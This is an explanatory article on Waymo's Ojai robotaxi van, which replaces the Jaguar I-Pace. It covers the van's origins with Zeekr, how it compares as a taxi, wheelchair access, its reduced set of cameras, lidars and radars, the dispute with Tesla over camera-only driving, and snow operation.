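# Waymo's Ojai and the replacement of the Jaguar I-Pace

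## Why is Waymo replacing the Jaguar I-Pace, and what is the Ojai?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service without human drivers. It grew out of Google's self-driving car project. Passengers order a ride through an app, and a car arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. Cars that carry paying passengers this way are called robotaxis. By late May 2026, the service had completed more than 20 million driverless trips in at least eleven cities, according to *Same Driver, new vehicle*, Waymo's post announcing the public launch of its newest vehicle.

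Until then, every robotaxi in Waymo's public fleet was a Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV that Jaguar stopped making in December 2024. Its replacement is the Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi"), an electric van. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds it in Ningbo, China, and Waymo adds the self-driving equipment at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. Members of the public first rode in it in the weeks after 28 May 2026, when Waymo had about 100 vans ready for passengers.

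### The driver and the car

Waymo makes the Waymo Driver, a package of sensors, computer and software that goes onto other manufacturers' vehicles. *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Girnus, 2026) quotes a Waymo representative who told the magazine *New Mobility* in 2022, "We are a technology company focused on building a driver, not a vehicle." The sensors are cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). The software uses their signals to work out what is around the car and how those objects are likely to move, then chooses a path and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The carmaker supplies everything else, including the battery, crash protection and seats.

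Zeekr ships the Ojai van without any self-driving or communications equipment, and workers in Mesa then install and check the Waymo Driver.

This arrangement lets Waymo change cars without developing its driving system again from scratch. It has changed cars before. Until 2023, its fleet included Chrysler Pacifica hybrid minivans, which used the fourth generation of the system. The I-Pace uses the fifth generation. The Ojai uses the sixth, which has fewer sensors and which Waymo is also fitting to the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

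Waymo's driving system is less independent of the car than the slogan suggests. Each of these changes of car has come with a new generation of hardware, and Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo engineered the sixth generation around the Zeekr van. According to NOTUS's *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*, Waymo spokesman Matthew Walsh told a council hearing in Washington, D.C., in July 2026 that a vehicle must meet "very unique specifications" before the company can fit its technology.

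### The Jaguar I-Pace

Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover announced their partnership in March 2018, the same month Jaguar launched the I-Pace. Jaguar planned to build up to 20,000 of the cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, and Jaguar Land Rover (2018) estimated that they could make a million trips a day. Road tests would start that year and driverless service in 2020.

Waymo met neither the date nor the number. It was only beginning to offer I-Pace rides to selected "trusted tester" customers in San Francisco in August 2021, according to The Star's *After riding in several driverless cars, how does Waymo's latest compare?* (2021). Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) put the commercial fleet, meaning the vehicles in passenger service, at a little over 1,500 in May 2025. Waymo then intended to add "over 2,000 more" I-Paces by the end of 2026, which would make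 roughly 3,500 cars, less than a fifth of the 2018 figure. That figure also looks ambitious compared with Jaguar's total I-Pace sales, which peaked at just over 17,000 worldwide in 2019 and which InsideEVs (2024) expected to reach about 70,000 over the model's lifetime.

Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace for reasons that had little to do with taxis. Sales in America and Europe were around 15,000 a year in 2019 and 2020 and later fell to less than a third of that. Autocar's *Goodbye Jaguar I-Pace* attributes the decline to weak demand for electric cars generally, a high price, regular software glitches, a real range of about 70 percent of the advertised 292 miles, and cheaper competitors. In 2024 Jaguar dropped five of its six models at once to make way for a new electric lineup. A company spokesperson told Top Gear (2024) that Magna Steyr, the contract manufacturer in Graz, Austria, would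 stop building the I-Pace that December.

Waymo received its last I-Pace delivery in early 2025. *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name* (George, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Waymo still had about 1,000 I-Paces "on order", but Jaguar had stopped making the car a year earlier. The 1,000 cars were almost certainly the remainder of the 2,000 that Waymo already owned and had yet to fit with self-driving equipment.

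The supply of new Jaguars is finite, so Waymo has to find another car if it wants to grow. S&P Global's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028* gives the end of I-Pace production as the reason Waymo needs new partners. "Replacement" here means that new vehicles are no longer Jaguars, not that Waymo is scrapping the old ones. George reports that the existing cars have hundreds of thousands of miles left in them, and Waymo's spokesman Chris Bonelli told him that some cities may see Jaguars, Zeekrs and Hyundais side by side.

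Waymo and Zeekr announced their agreement in December 2021, three years before I-Pace production ended, so the end of production also cannot be the whole explanation. The announcement came four months after the first testers rode in I-Paces in San Francisco. Waymo wanted a different kind of vehicle in any case. It argues, according to Transport Topics, that a more purpose-built car improves both the company's economics and the passenger's ride.

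### From Gothenburg to Mesa

Zeekr is an electric-car brand of Geely, the Chinese group that also owns Volvo. Under the 2021 agreement, Zeekr's engineers at CEVT, a development center in Gothenburg, Sweden, would design the vehicle on a new platform, SEA-M. Waymo would take delivery in the United States and add its Driver there, according to Gasgoo's *Geely's Zeekr, Waymo partner on autonomous ride-hailing vehicle*. Waymo (2021) promised a flat floor, a low step, no pillar between the front and rear doors, and "one day" a cabin without a steering wheel or pedals. TimesLIVE's *Waymo and Zeekr partner on e-hailing pod* (2021) described one version of the interior with driver controls and one without.

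Prototypes of the van appeared on winter roads in Sweden in 2022. Waymo received its first vans in 2024 and began testing them on American streets that year. Series production in Ningbo started in December 2024, the same month the I-Pace line in Graz was due to close.

The van has had several names, which makes older reports hard to follow. Zeekr's internal code for it is CM1e. Waymo presented it as the Zeekr RT in January 2025 at CES, the technology show in Las Vegas, and renamed it the Ojai at CES a year later, after a small town in the mountains northwest of Los Angeles. Bonelli told George that American consumers are not especially familiar with the Zeekr brand. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go* (2026) suggests that Waymo also wanted to keep a Chinese manufacturer out of the name. Waymo has not given that as a reason, though the two motives would be hard to tell apart.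 Ojai is pronounced "Oh, hi," and the van may greet passengers with those words and their name.

Waymo changed little besides the name. BusinessGhana's *Waymo is rebranding its Zeekr robotaxi* (2026) reports that Waymo made the bluish paint more silver and kept the same sensors. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether a robotaxi company may carry passengers and charge them, Waymo noted that the Ojai is the same Zeekr platform that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already approved for driverless use.

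On 12 February 2026, Waymo announced that it was beginning driverless operation with its sixth-generation system, and employees in San Francisco and Los Angeles were the first to ride. On 28 May, the company invited selected members of the public in those two cities and Phoenix to sign up for free rides. The I-Pace had entered service through the same "trusted tester" process five years earlier.

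### The two vehicles as taxis

In *Waymo Launches Spacious Ojai Robotaxi in Major Cities. We Tested It*, Business Insider reporters Lee and Jetha (2026) describe trying the van in San Francisco shortly before the launch, with six suitcases and a Waymo spokesperson on board. They stood two checked bags upright in the back, stacked two carry-ons on top and put the last two bags in the passenger row. Three bags had been a tight fit in the I-Pace. Waymo told them that the two trunks are of similar size, so the extra room seems to come from the van's height. They also found about a foot more legroom in the rear. On the trip, the spokesperson first entered the wrong address, then the van stopped twice to contact rider support, and the group never reached the intended hotel. Waymo said the Driver had paused to confirm its reading of the surroundings.

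| | Jaguar I-Pace | Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Crossover SUV | Boxy minivan |
| Passengers | Four | Four |
| Doors | Hinged | Sliding |
| Floor | Higher step, lower ceiling | Low step, completely flat |
| Luggage | Three bags, with some rearranging | Four bags in the trunk, two more in the cabin |
| Battery | 90 kWh | 76 or 93 kWh, depending on the source |
| Charging | 400-volt system | 800-volt by most reports |
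| Screens | Front and back | Three, showing different things to different seats |
| Cleaning and repair | Leather seats | "Easy-to-clean" interior, according to EV Magazine; little detail on repair |

The 90 kilowatt-hours listed for the I-Pace's battery is Jaguar's published capacity, which *Jaguar confirms it will kill off I-Pace electric car* repeats. For the Ojai, George gives 76 kilowatt-hours but says only that this "is believed" to be right. The standard battery in the Zeekr Mix, a family van on the same platform, is the same size, so the Mix's figure may have been mistakenly applied to the Ojai. US certification documents list the Ojai's pack at 93 kilowatt-hours, which would make it about as large as the Jaguar's.

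The battery's voltage is also uncertain. George cites "various reports" for an 800-volt system, but Waymo's guidance for emergency crews has described a 400-volt battery. An 800-volt system can charge faster because it needs half the current of a 400-volt system to deliver the same power, and so produces less heat. Faster charging would be more useful to a taxi than extra range, since trips are short and the car earns no fares while it charges. It is a likely advantage of the Ojai, but Waymo has not published charging times that would confirm it.

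The I-Pace has passenger screens in the front and back and two charging ports, according to LAist's *We took self-driving Waymo cars for a test ride*. The Ojai has three screens, which can show different things. In an example from Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, a lone passenger in the right rear seat gets the full controls while the other two screens show a simple trip status or the music. A "Calm Mode" dims the display. Passengers can also talk to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to set the temperature or ask about a building outside. Gemini can pass on a request to pull over, but otherwise it has no part in steering or routing the vehicle.

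Upkeep is the part of the comparison with the least information. EV Magazine's *Meet the Ojai* mentions easy-to-clean interiors but doesn't explain what makes them so. Waymo's launch post doesn't cover how long a van takes to clean or what happens when a sliding door breaks. These details matter for a vehicle that strangers use all day, and they directly affect whether a purpose-built taxi is cheaper to run.

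Not everyone prefers the new van. TravelSort's *Waymo Ojai* (2026) describes a San Francisco ride on which the blogger expected a Jaguar and disliked nearly everything about the substitute. The upholstery was scratchy where the I-Pace had smooth leather, the front seat reclined less, and the sound was tinny. The suspension was worst, making it impossible for a passenger prone to motion sickness to work on the way. This is one blogger's ride on bad roads, but the I-Pace was a luxury car, priced from about $72,000 in its last year, not counting Waymo's additions, so some loss of comfort would not be surprising. Lee and Jetha praised the van's interior as plush but were disappointed that it still carries only four passengers despite all its room.

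### How far the Ojai is purpose-built

The missing fifth seat is relevant to the often repeated claim that the Ojai was designed as a robotaxi. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) describes a vehicle "designed specifically for robotaxi use". InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* describes vans made by Zeekr and "retrofitted" with Waymo's equipment, a term that could equally apply to the I-Pace.

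George reports that the Ojai shares much of its hardware with Zeekr's other models. The most similar is the Mix, which went on sale to Chinese families in 2024. It has the same underpinnings, a rear motor and a similar pillarless doorway. Someone who knows the Mix could easily mistake the Ojai for one with sensors on the roof.

The dates suggest that the robotaxi was not adapted from the Zeekr Mix. The Petersen Automotive Museum in Los Angeles has shown an early example, and its *2022 Zeekr CM1e Prototype* describes sliding central doors, a low flat floor and five seats, all present two years before the Mix reached customers. Zeekr intended the version of the SEA-M platform beneath the prototype for robotaxis and logistics vehicles, according to BusinessGhana, and it makes the van only for Waymo. Sharing a platform with the Mix proves little, because carmakers build most of their models on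 shared platforms. The body and cabin can fairly be called purpose-built, but the parts underneath are standard Zeekr components.

A stronger objection is that the Ojai still has a steering wheel and a driver's seat that passengers may not use. The 2022 prototype had a removable wheel, and early concepts had none. EVwire reports that Waymo added the wheel to meet current regulations. Newmobility.news writes that the Ojai, unlike the Jaguar, did not need a cabin designed around a driver, which is true of the rear but overstated for the front. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, built its own vehicle without driver controls. A Waymo spokesperson told Business Insider that the company might one day remove the wheel to make room for a fifth passenger. For now, the Ojai seats as many people as the Jaguar, and the 2021 promise is unfulfilled.

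### Disabled riders

Waymo presents accessibility as part of the Ojai's design. The low step and flat floor make it easier to get in, and a handle built into the seat gives riders support as they get in and out. The cabin has braille, and the system works with screen readers, which read text aloud to blind users. The Waymo Accessibility Network, a group of disability organizations that advises the company, includes the American Council of the Blind and the American Association of People with Disabilities.

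Blind people have much to gain from any robotaxi. Claire Stanley, an advocacy director at the American Council of the Blind, has had drivers pull up, see her guide dog and refuse to take her. In a driverless car, there is no driver to refuse a passenger out of dislike for dogs. Stanley told NOTUS that a driverless ride brings a feeling of "freedom" and "autonomy" to an adult who has never been able to drive. Her organization belongs to Waymo's network, so she is not entirely impartial.

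Wheelchair users may be able to ride in the Ojai if they can move onto a car seat and fold the chair, but those who must stay in their chairs cannot. EV Magazine's claim that the low step makes boarding natural for wheelchair users is therefore wrong for this second group. Waymo offers them rides in other vehicles with human drivers, according to its *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* page. Riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles can request one in the app, and those in Phoenix have to call Waymo's support line. In Las Vegas, Waymo gives them the phone numbers of three cab companies.

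The Las Vegas arrangement followed a dispute over wheelchair access. Nevada's transportation regulator approved a Waymo fleet of up to 1,000 vehicles in August 2026. Within days Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York whose power wheelchair weighs 388 pounds, petitioned the agency to halt the rollout until Waymo showed how it would serve people like her. "You can't fold them up. You can't store them in a trunk," she told Girnus. The agency replied that an outsider could challenge its decision only in court. Under Nevada law, a company without an accessible vehicle must direct the passenger to another provider, if one is available. Streetsblog's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026) reported in September that Waymo had no contract for such rides in the state. A list of phone numbers may satisfy the rule, but it doesn't answer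 Brickl's question of whether the other providers' cabs can carry a chair like hers.

She also fears that robotaxis will take business from the few services that can carry wheelchair users. In Washington, taxis make about 96 percent of the city's wheelchair-accessible trips, more than 166,000 of them in 2025, and a fifth of each taxi company's fleet must be accessible. A bill before the city council would allow robotaxis without any such requirement. In April 2026, Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* welcomed Waymo's arrival as "an exciting step" on condition that accessible options become "a guarantee, not just a PR talking point".

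Walsh testified in Washington that Waymo had found no electric platform that is fully wheelchair-accessible and also suits its technology. Such a vehicle is hard to build because electric cars carry their batteries under the floor, where a van needs space for a ramp to reach a low entrance. Streetsblog notes that other robotaxi companies face the same problem; the Zoox vehicle cannot take wheelchairs either. Jonathan Rogers, who heads the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, was unimpressed. He told NOTUS that taxi companies are "tiny little small businesses" that do not own most of the cars in their fleets or employ the drivers directly, yet the city holds them to the 20 percent rule.

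Walsh's argument also fits the I-Pace better than the Ojai. Jaguar designed the I-Pace for private buyers, and Waymo had to take it as it was. Zeekr designed the Ojai for robotaxi service under an agreement with Waymo, which advertised the flat floor as a means to "more accessible entry". If a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi needs a carmaker willing to design one from the start, Waymo had that kind of partner in 2021. Tesla says it is developing such a vehicle but has given no date.

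## How does the Ojai see, by day and in the dark, with fewer sensors?

The Ojai has 23 cameras, lidars and radars in total, compared with 40 on the I-Pace. Waymo removed 17 sensors, 16 of them cameras. The van still has all three types of sensor, plus microphones, and its lidar and radar work without daylight. Waymo says the Ojai's cameras are better than the I-Pace's, but it has published few measurements, and there appears to be no outside test of the van's sensors at night.

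### What each sensor measures

Cameras record the light that objects reflect or give off. They are the only sensors on the vehicle that register color, so the Waymo Driver relies on them to tell a red light from a green one and to read temporary road signs. Because cameras depend on incoming light, they perform poorly in darkness and glare. Software has to estimate distance from the image, since cameras don't measure it directly. A leaf or dirt on the lens can block the view entirely.

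Lidar supplies its own light by firing millions of laser pulses. A pulse that comes back after two millionths of a second has hit something 300 meters away. The returns form a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings that is as clear on a moonless night as at noon. Lidar can't detect the color of a traffic signal, though, and heavy spray scatters its pulses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) credits lidar with "millimeter precision", but the company's technical post from February refers to "centimeter-scale range accuracy".

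Radar uses radio waves a few millimeters long, which pass through rain, fog and dust better than light does. It also measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo and a receding one lowers it. But radar gives a coarser picture, and ordinary car radar tracks moving objects well but stationary ones less well. For the I-Pace, Waymo (2020) developed an "imaging radar" with enough resolution to track objects that are moving, barely moving or stopped.

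The microphones, which Waymo calls external audio receivers, pick up sirens and railroad crossings. They can often detect which way a siren is traveling before the emergency vehicle is visible, which no other sensor on the van can do. Wind noise interferes with them at high speed, so Waymo places them around the roof dome to reduce it.

### How the Waymo Driver combines the signals

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described how the company's software combines sensor data in a talk to startup founders in the summer of 2026. According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), each type of sensor has its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw data into a compact numerical description. The software fuses these descriptions into a single view of the world.

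Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Sensor Fusion Encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Its output includes the objects around the car and their types. Combining data over time lets the system keep track of objects it can no longer detect. If a car disappears behind a truck on the freeway, the Driver can still account for that car before changing lanes.

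A separate safety system checks each path the software proposes against the laws of physics and traffic rules. A detailed map of lanes, curbs and signs helps when visibility is poor. For unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, Waymo adds a model trained with Gemini that supplies hints about what the scene means but is too slow to control the car from moment to moment. This model is separate from the Gemini assistant in the cabin.

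Fusion is most useful when the sensors disagree. In one example from Waymo (2021), a camera detects a stop sign that is really a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Lidar measures the shape of what is there, which helps the software reject the false sign. In another example, a truck approaches slow traffic on a freeway. Cameras and radar detect the traffic from far away and the truck begins to slow down. Lidar then adds finer detail as the gap closes.

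When it announced the sixth-generation system, Waymo (2024) wrote that redundancy provides "safe backup functions", while Dolgov said in his talk that the sensor types are "not backups to each other". The two descriptions are compatible because all the sensors contribute during normal driving, and those still working can take over some of the job when one fails. Dolgov showed a Waymo vehicle that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. This shows that the car could return safely, but not that it could have gone on carrying passengers with a blocked sensor.

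The redundancy extends beyond the sensors. Waymo's page on the Driver lists a second computer that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails, independent collision-avoidance systems, and duplicate steering and braking.

### From 40 sensors to 23

| Sensor | I-Pace | Ojai | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | 55% |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| Radars | 6 | 6 | None |
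| Total | 40 | 23 | 42.5% |

Waymo's own pages confirm nearly all of these numbers. The 2024 announcement lists the Ojai's 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The page on the Driver lists 29 cameras for the I-Pace, and the 2020 post describes one lidar with an all-round view and four more around the sides of the car. The post doesn't give the number of radars, so the figure of six for the I-Pace comes from 9to5Google's *Waymo’s 6th-generation hardware has a ‘significantly reduced cost’*.

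The often repeated "42 percent" is therefore correct as the reduction in all sensors, and Electrek reports it correctly. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* wrongly measures it against the I-Pace's 29 cameras. Going from 29 cameras to 13 is a cut of 55 percent, and comparing all 23 of the Ojai's sensors with the I-Pace's 29 cameras would give only 21 percent. Waymo's technical posts don't use the 42 percent figure. In February 2026 the company said only that the new system has "less than half the number of cameras", which fits 13 against 29.

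The totals exclude microphones because Waymo has not said how many there are. The Ojai's numbers predate series production. Waymo said at the time that it could swap sensing components to suit local conditions, and it did not repeat the full list in February 2026. When Waymo announced a silver version of the van in October, it described new seats, trim and a phone charger but no sensor changes. Twenty-three is the best available count for the vans now on the road.

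### What makes up for the missing cameras

The Ojai makes up for having fewer sensors mainly with a new 17-megapixel imager, the chip that turns light into a digital picture. Waymo (2026) says it can cover the area around the vehicle with fewer of these than it would need with 5- or 8-megapixel chips. This is plausible, since thirteen 17-megapixel cameras would record 221 megapixels at once, and matching that would take 28 8-megapixel cameras, nearly the number on the I-Pace. The comparison is rough because Waymo has not given the resolution of the Jaguar's cameras or said whether all 13 of the Ojai's use the new chip.

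Dividing a chip of the same size into more pixels leaves less light for each one, so more pixels alone do not help in the dark. Waymo says the imager is also a generation ahead of other automotive cameras in low-light sensitivity and in dynamic range, the range from darkest to brightest that a camera can record in one picture. A wide dynamic range is especially useful on city streets at night, where a pedestrian in shadow may stand next to a car with its high beams on. Waymo says the cameras can bring out details in such scenes despite direct glare.

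Waymo has not published a figure for either property. The sample pictures in the February post compare the new camera with "a traditional automotive camera", not with the one on the I-Pace. Waymo says the new cameras outperform the fifth-generation ones, but readers cannot check by how much.

Placement also affects how many sensors a vehicle needs. In a post about the I-Pace's system, Waymo (2020) explained that each type of sensor needs a different field of view and that the housings must not block one another. The resulting layout on the Jaguar, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, has four lidars at waist height on the front, sides and rear, and six cameras that help identify what the lidars detect. On the Ojai, short-range lidars cover the same areas as cameras, so the software can determine accurately how far away the objects in the image are. This is useful close to the van,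 where a cyclist may be passing or someone may be opening a car door.

Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint that cameras, lidar and radar each cover the full circle around the vehicle. If one camera fails, the lidar and radar should therefore still cover that direction. But with 13 cameras instead of 29, each supplies a larger share of the color image, so losing one probably matters more. Waymo says it has kept its "safety-critical redundancies" but hasn't published which sensors the van can lose and still finish a trip.

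Waymo also redesigned how the lidar illuminates a scene and processes the returning light, to see farther, penetrate spray on freeways and avoid the distortion that very reflective signs can cause in a point cloud. The radar has more sensitive chips and new algorithms for rain and snow. These changes could make up for some of the lost cameras at night, though neither sensor can replace a camera's ability to read a sign.

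Waymo has also moved more of the processing into chips of its own design, replacing several separate components. This simplifies the hardware and, according to the company, helps the new cameras outperform the old ones at lower cost. The chips don't add information that the sensors failed to collect. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much".

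### The 500-meter claim

Several reports credit the Ojai with long-range night vision. The Next Web writes that its cameras can "identify objects up to 500 metres away in darkness". The claim predates the van's public launch, as Automotive Dive attributed to Waymo in August 2024 the ability to identify objects at that distance "in darkness or poor weather conditions". SiliconANGLE's *Waymo debuts sixth-generation Driver autonomous driving system* (2024) described the system as able to detect obstacles more than 1,600 feet away.

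Waymo made a vaguer claim in its 2024 announcement, which says that the sensor suite provides "overlapping fields of view, all around the vehicle, up to 500 meters away", by day and night and "in a range of weather conditions". That claim doesn't attribute the distance to a particular sensor or use the words "detect" or "identify".

The difference between those two words is important for safety. Detecting an object means registering that something is there. Identifying it means working out what it is, such as a pedestrian rather than a trash can, which the software needs to know to predict what the object will do next. A field of view is only the area a sensor covers, and an object inside it may still be too dark or too small to register, or return too faint an echo.

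Older material on the I-Pace suggests where the distance may come from. In 2020, Waymo said the Jaguar's cameras could identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 meters away, but it didn't say they could do so at night. It said the lidar had a range of more than 300 meters and worked on moonless nights. In 2021, it gave a more modest example, a pedestrian on a dark street "an entire city block away".

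Petersen Automotive Museum's *2021 Jaguar I-Pace* gives the car's sensors as a whole a range of "up to three football fields", or roughly 300 meters, day or night. Waymo's corresponding figure for the new system is 500 meters. The increase may reflect a real improvement in lidar or radar, but a camera range of 500 meters predates the Ojai. Waymo has not published the range of any individual sensor on the van, and it did not repeat the 500-meter figure in its launch post in May 2026 or its technical post in February.

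There is reason to doubt that the cameras can identify everything at 500 meters in darkness, because headlights don't reach nearly that far. A camera could pick out a traffic signal or another car's taillights at that distance because they give off their own light, but a person in dark clothes on an unlit road would be much harder to see.

Even in daylight, how much detail a camera captures at a distance depends on its lens. At 500 meters, a person 1.7 meters tall spans about a fifth of a degree. On an image sensor 4,800 pixels wide, a plausible width for 17 megapixels, that person would be around 10 pixels tall with a 90-degree lens and around 30 with a 30-degree lens. Ten pixels may be enough to notice something but leave little detail for identifying it.

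At 65 mph, a vehicle covers 29 meters per second, so it reaches a stationary object 500 meters away in about 17 seconds and one 300 meters away in about 10. On a dry road, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs around 90 meters to stop, less than a third of the I-Pace's 300-meter lidar range. The additional 200 meters would give the Ojai seven more seconds to slow gently or change lanes, which is useful on a freeway but rarely decides whether the car can stop in time. An oncoming car at the same speed would halve the available time. In a city, buildings and parked vehicles usually block the view long before 500 meters.

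### Evidence from outside Waymo

Waymo's cars routinely drive at night. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes the I-Pace as intended to operate "at all times of day and night". The I-Pace's years of service are good evidence that its fifth-generation system can handle darkness, but weaker evidence that the Ojai can, because the Ojai has fewer than half as many cameras. The crash summary that Waymo published in September 2026 doesn't separate day from night, so it doesn't help show how well the Ojai drives in the dark.

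In his talk, Dolgov showed three scenes in which the camera images were almost useless but the lidar showed people clearly. In one, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road after dark. In another, children chased dogs across a street with no streetlights or headlights on them. In the third, a dust storm in Phoenix hid a pedestrian at the roadside. Waymo selected these examples, so they don't show how often lidar detects people whom cameras miss, or how often lidar misses someone.

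Independent tests of other vehicles offer some indirect support. In 2021 Waymo cited the American Automobile Association's tests of driver-assistance features in ordinary cars. In those tests, systems using only cameras and radar often failed to protect pedestrians in the dark. The results don't establish that adding lidar solves the problem, and the cameras and software tested are now several years old.

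In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and dust involving Teslas running Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software. *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026) links the inquiry to Tesla's decision not to use lidar. The investigation covers private cars with a person at the wheel, so it does not compare one robotaxi with another.

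### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla is the main company betting that a robotaxi needs only cameras. It stopped using radar in 2021 and dropped its ultrasonic parking sensors the following year. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported the decision to drop radar and experts' doubts about it. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's planned Cybercab as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar.

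Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that because people can drive with two eyes and a brain, cameras and a sufficiently capable neural network should be enough too. Tesla can also train that network on the billions of miles its customers have covered with Full Self-Driving, far more than Waymo's whole fleet has driven. In this view, the difficult part of driving is understanding the scene, and money spent on lidar goes to the wrong problem.

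He also argues that extra sensors can make a car more dangerous. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in August 2025 (quoted in Electrek, 2025). He calls the problem "sensor contention" and says Tesla turned off its radars to improve safety. The worry is reasonable, because a radar echo from a harmless metal object could make a car brake unnecessarily, and software that resolves a conflict between sensors wrongly might ignore a real obstacle.

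Musk added that this was why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways", but they were already doing so. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reported that Waymo opened freeway trips to some paying passengers in November 2025, after more than a year of freeway rides for employees and their guests.

In response to the contention argument, Waymo says its software doesn't have to choose one sensor over another when they disagree. It learns from all the signals together, and a disagreement can itself be informative, as with the reflected stop sign. Different types of sensor also tend to fail for different reasons. Darkness affects every camera on a car at once, so adding more cameras gives little protection against it, while lidar is unaffected. This helps explain why Waymo removed 16 cameras from its design but kept all six radars and four of the five lidars.

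Dolgov accepts Musk's point about human eyes. In remarks quoted by CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But Waymo wants to be much safer than people, and he argues that with "weak sensing" the improvement in safety "flattens out way too early". He says each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 percent to 99.9 percent, takes about ten times the effort of the one before. A system can therefore improve quickly and give an impressive demonstration, yet still level off far below the reliability a driverless taxi needs.

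Waymo has tried a camera-only approach itself. In a project published as EMMA, it trained a general image-and-text model to produce driving paths from camera images. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that such a system drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude" short of what full autonomy requires. His assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because much of what he said was missing concerned training, namely realistic simulation and a way to score good and bad driving.

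Road results don't settle the matter yet either. Tesla has cited 380,000 driverless miles as support for its approach. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a reply that this is less than 0.2 percent of what Waymo had driven by March, and that Tesla decides for itself which incidents count as "notable". The distance is also too short to show much about fatal crashes, since American drivers average roughly 80 million miles per death. Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with safety monitors on board. But Tesla and Waymo also differ in their software, maps and testing, so it is hard to say how much the missing lidar contributes to that crash rate.

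A better test would remove sensors from one system and leave everything else the same. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had made this kind of comparison while training its models, and that visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than with any of them missing. Waymo has not released the numbers, and Musk gave none when he said Teslas became safer without radar.

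## Can the Ojai drive in snow?

Waymo designed the Ojai's self-driving system with snow in mind and has tested in snowy places for several winters, but there is little public evidence of how well the van handles heavy snow without a human driver. Denver is the first place where outsiders could observe this. Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, reported that selected members of the public could ride there from 1 September 2026. Denver then had no measurable snow until December. A storm covered its roads on 6 December, but there appears to be no published account yet of whether the vans kept running.

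### What Waymo claims

In May 2026, Waymo said the sixth-generation system was "enabling us to serve cities with even snowier conditions". This doesn't promise that the cars will drive in any snow, because a taxi company can serve a snowy city and still park its cars during storms. In February, Waymo had used the stronger phrase "extreme winter weather", but it was also describing places it could expand to. Spokesperson Sandy Karp did refer to driving in the weather itself, though as a design goal, when she said in Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?* that the system's purpose is to "sustain fully autonomous operations in more extreme winter weather conditions".

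Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, said in *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025) that the Jaguar's fifth-generation system can handle cold and light snow, and that Waymo was engineering the sixth generation, which the Ojai uses, for severe winter conditions. Even so, Waymo may pause service when roads become unsafe and most people stay home. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company did so there in November 2026 ahead of a forecast storm.

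Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), its fullest account of winter driving, promises "clear guidelines" on when vehicles will operate but gives no limit for snowfall, visibility or ice. When the Denver service opened, Waymo did not say whether the vans would drive in snow, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. If conditions worsen during a trip, the vehicle should stop safely. In the European Union, weather limits are part of a driverless vehicle's official approval, so Waymo would need to define them for the service it plans in Munich in late 2027.

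### Keeping the sensors clear

Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that snow, ice and slush stick to sensor housings and can "blind or degrade performance". Slush can cover a camera, a lidar and a radar at the same time, which weakens one of the main arguments for carrying all three, that they tend to fail for different reasons. A robotaxi also has no driver to scrape the slush off.

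Waymo relies on automatic cleaning. Chen described tiny mechanical wipers for the roof lidar and more powerful heaters to defrost all the sensors. Waymo says the cleaning system lets a vehicle keep serving riders "without needing to pull over".

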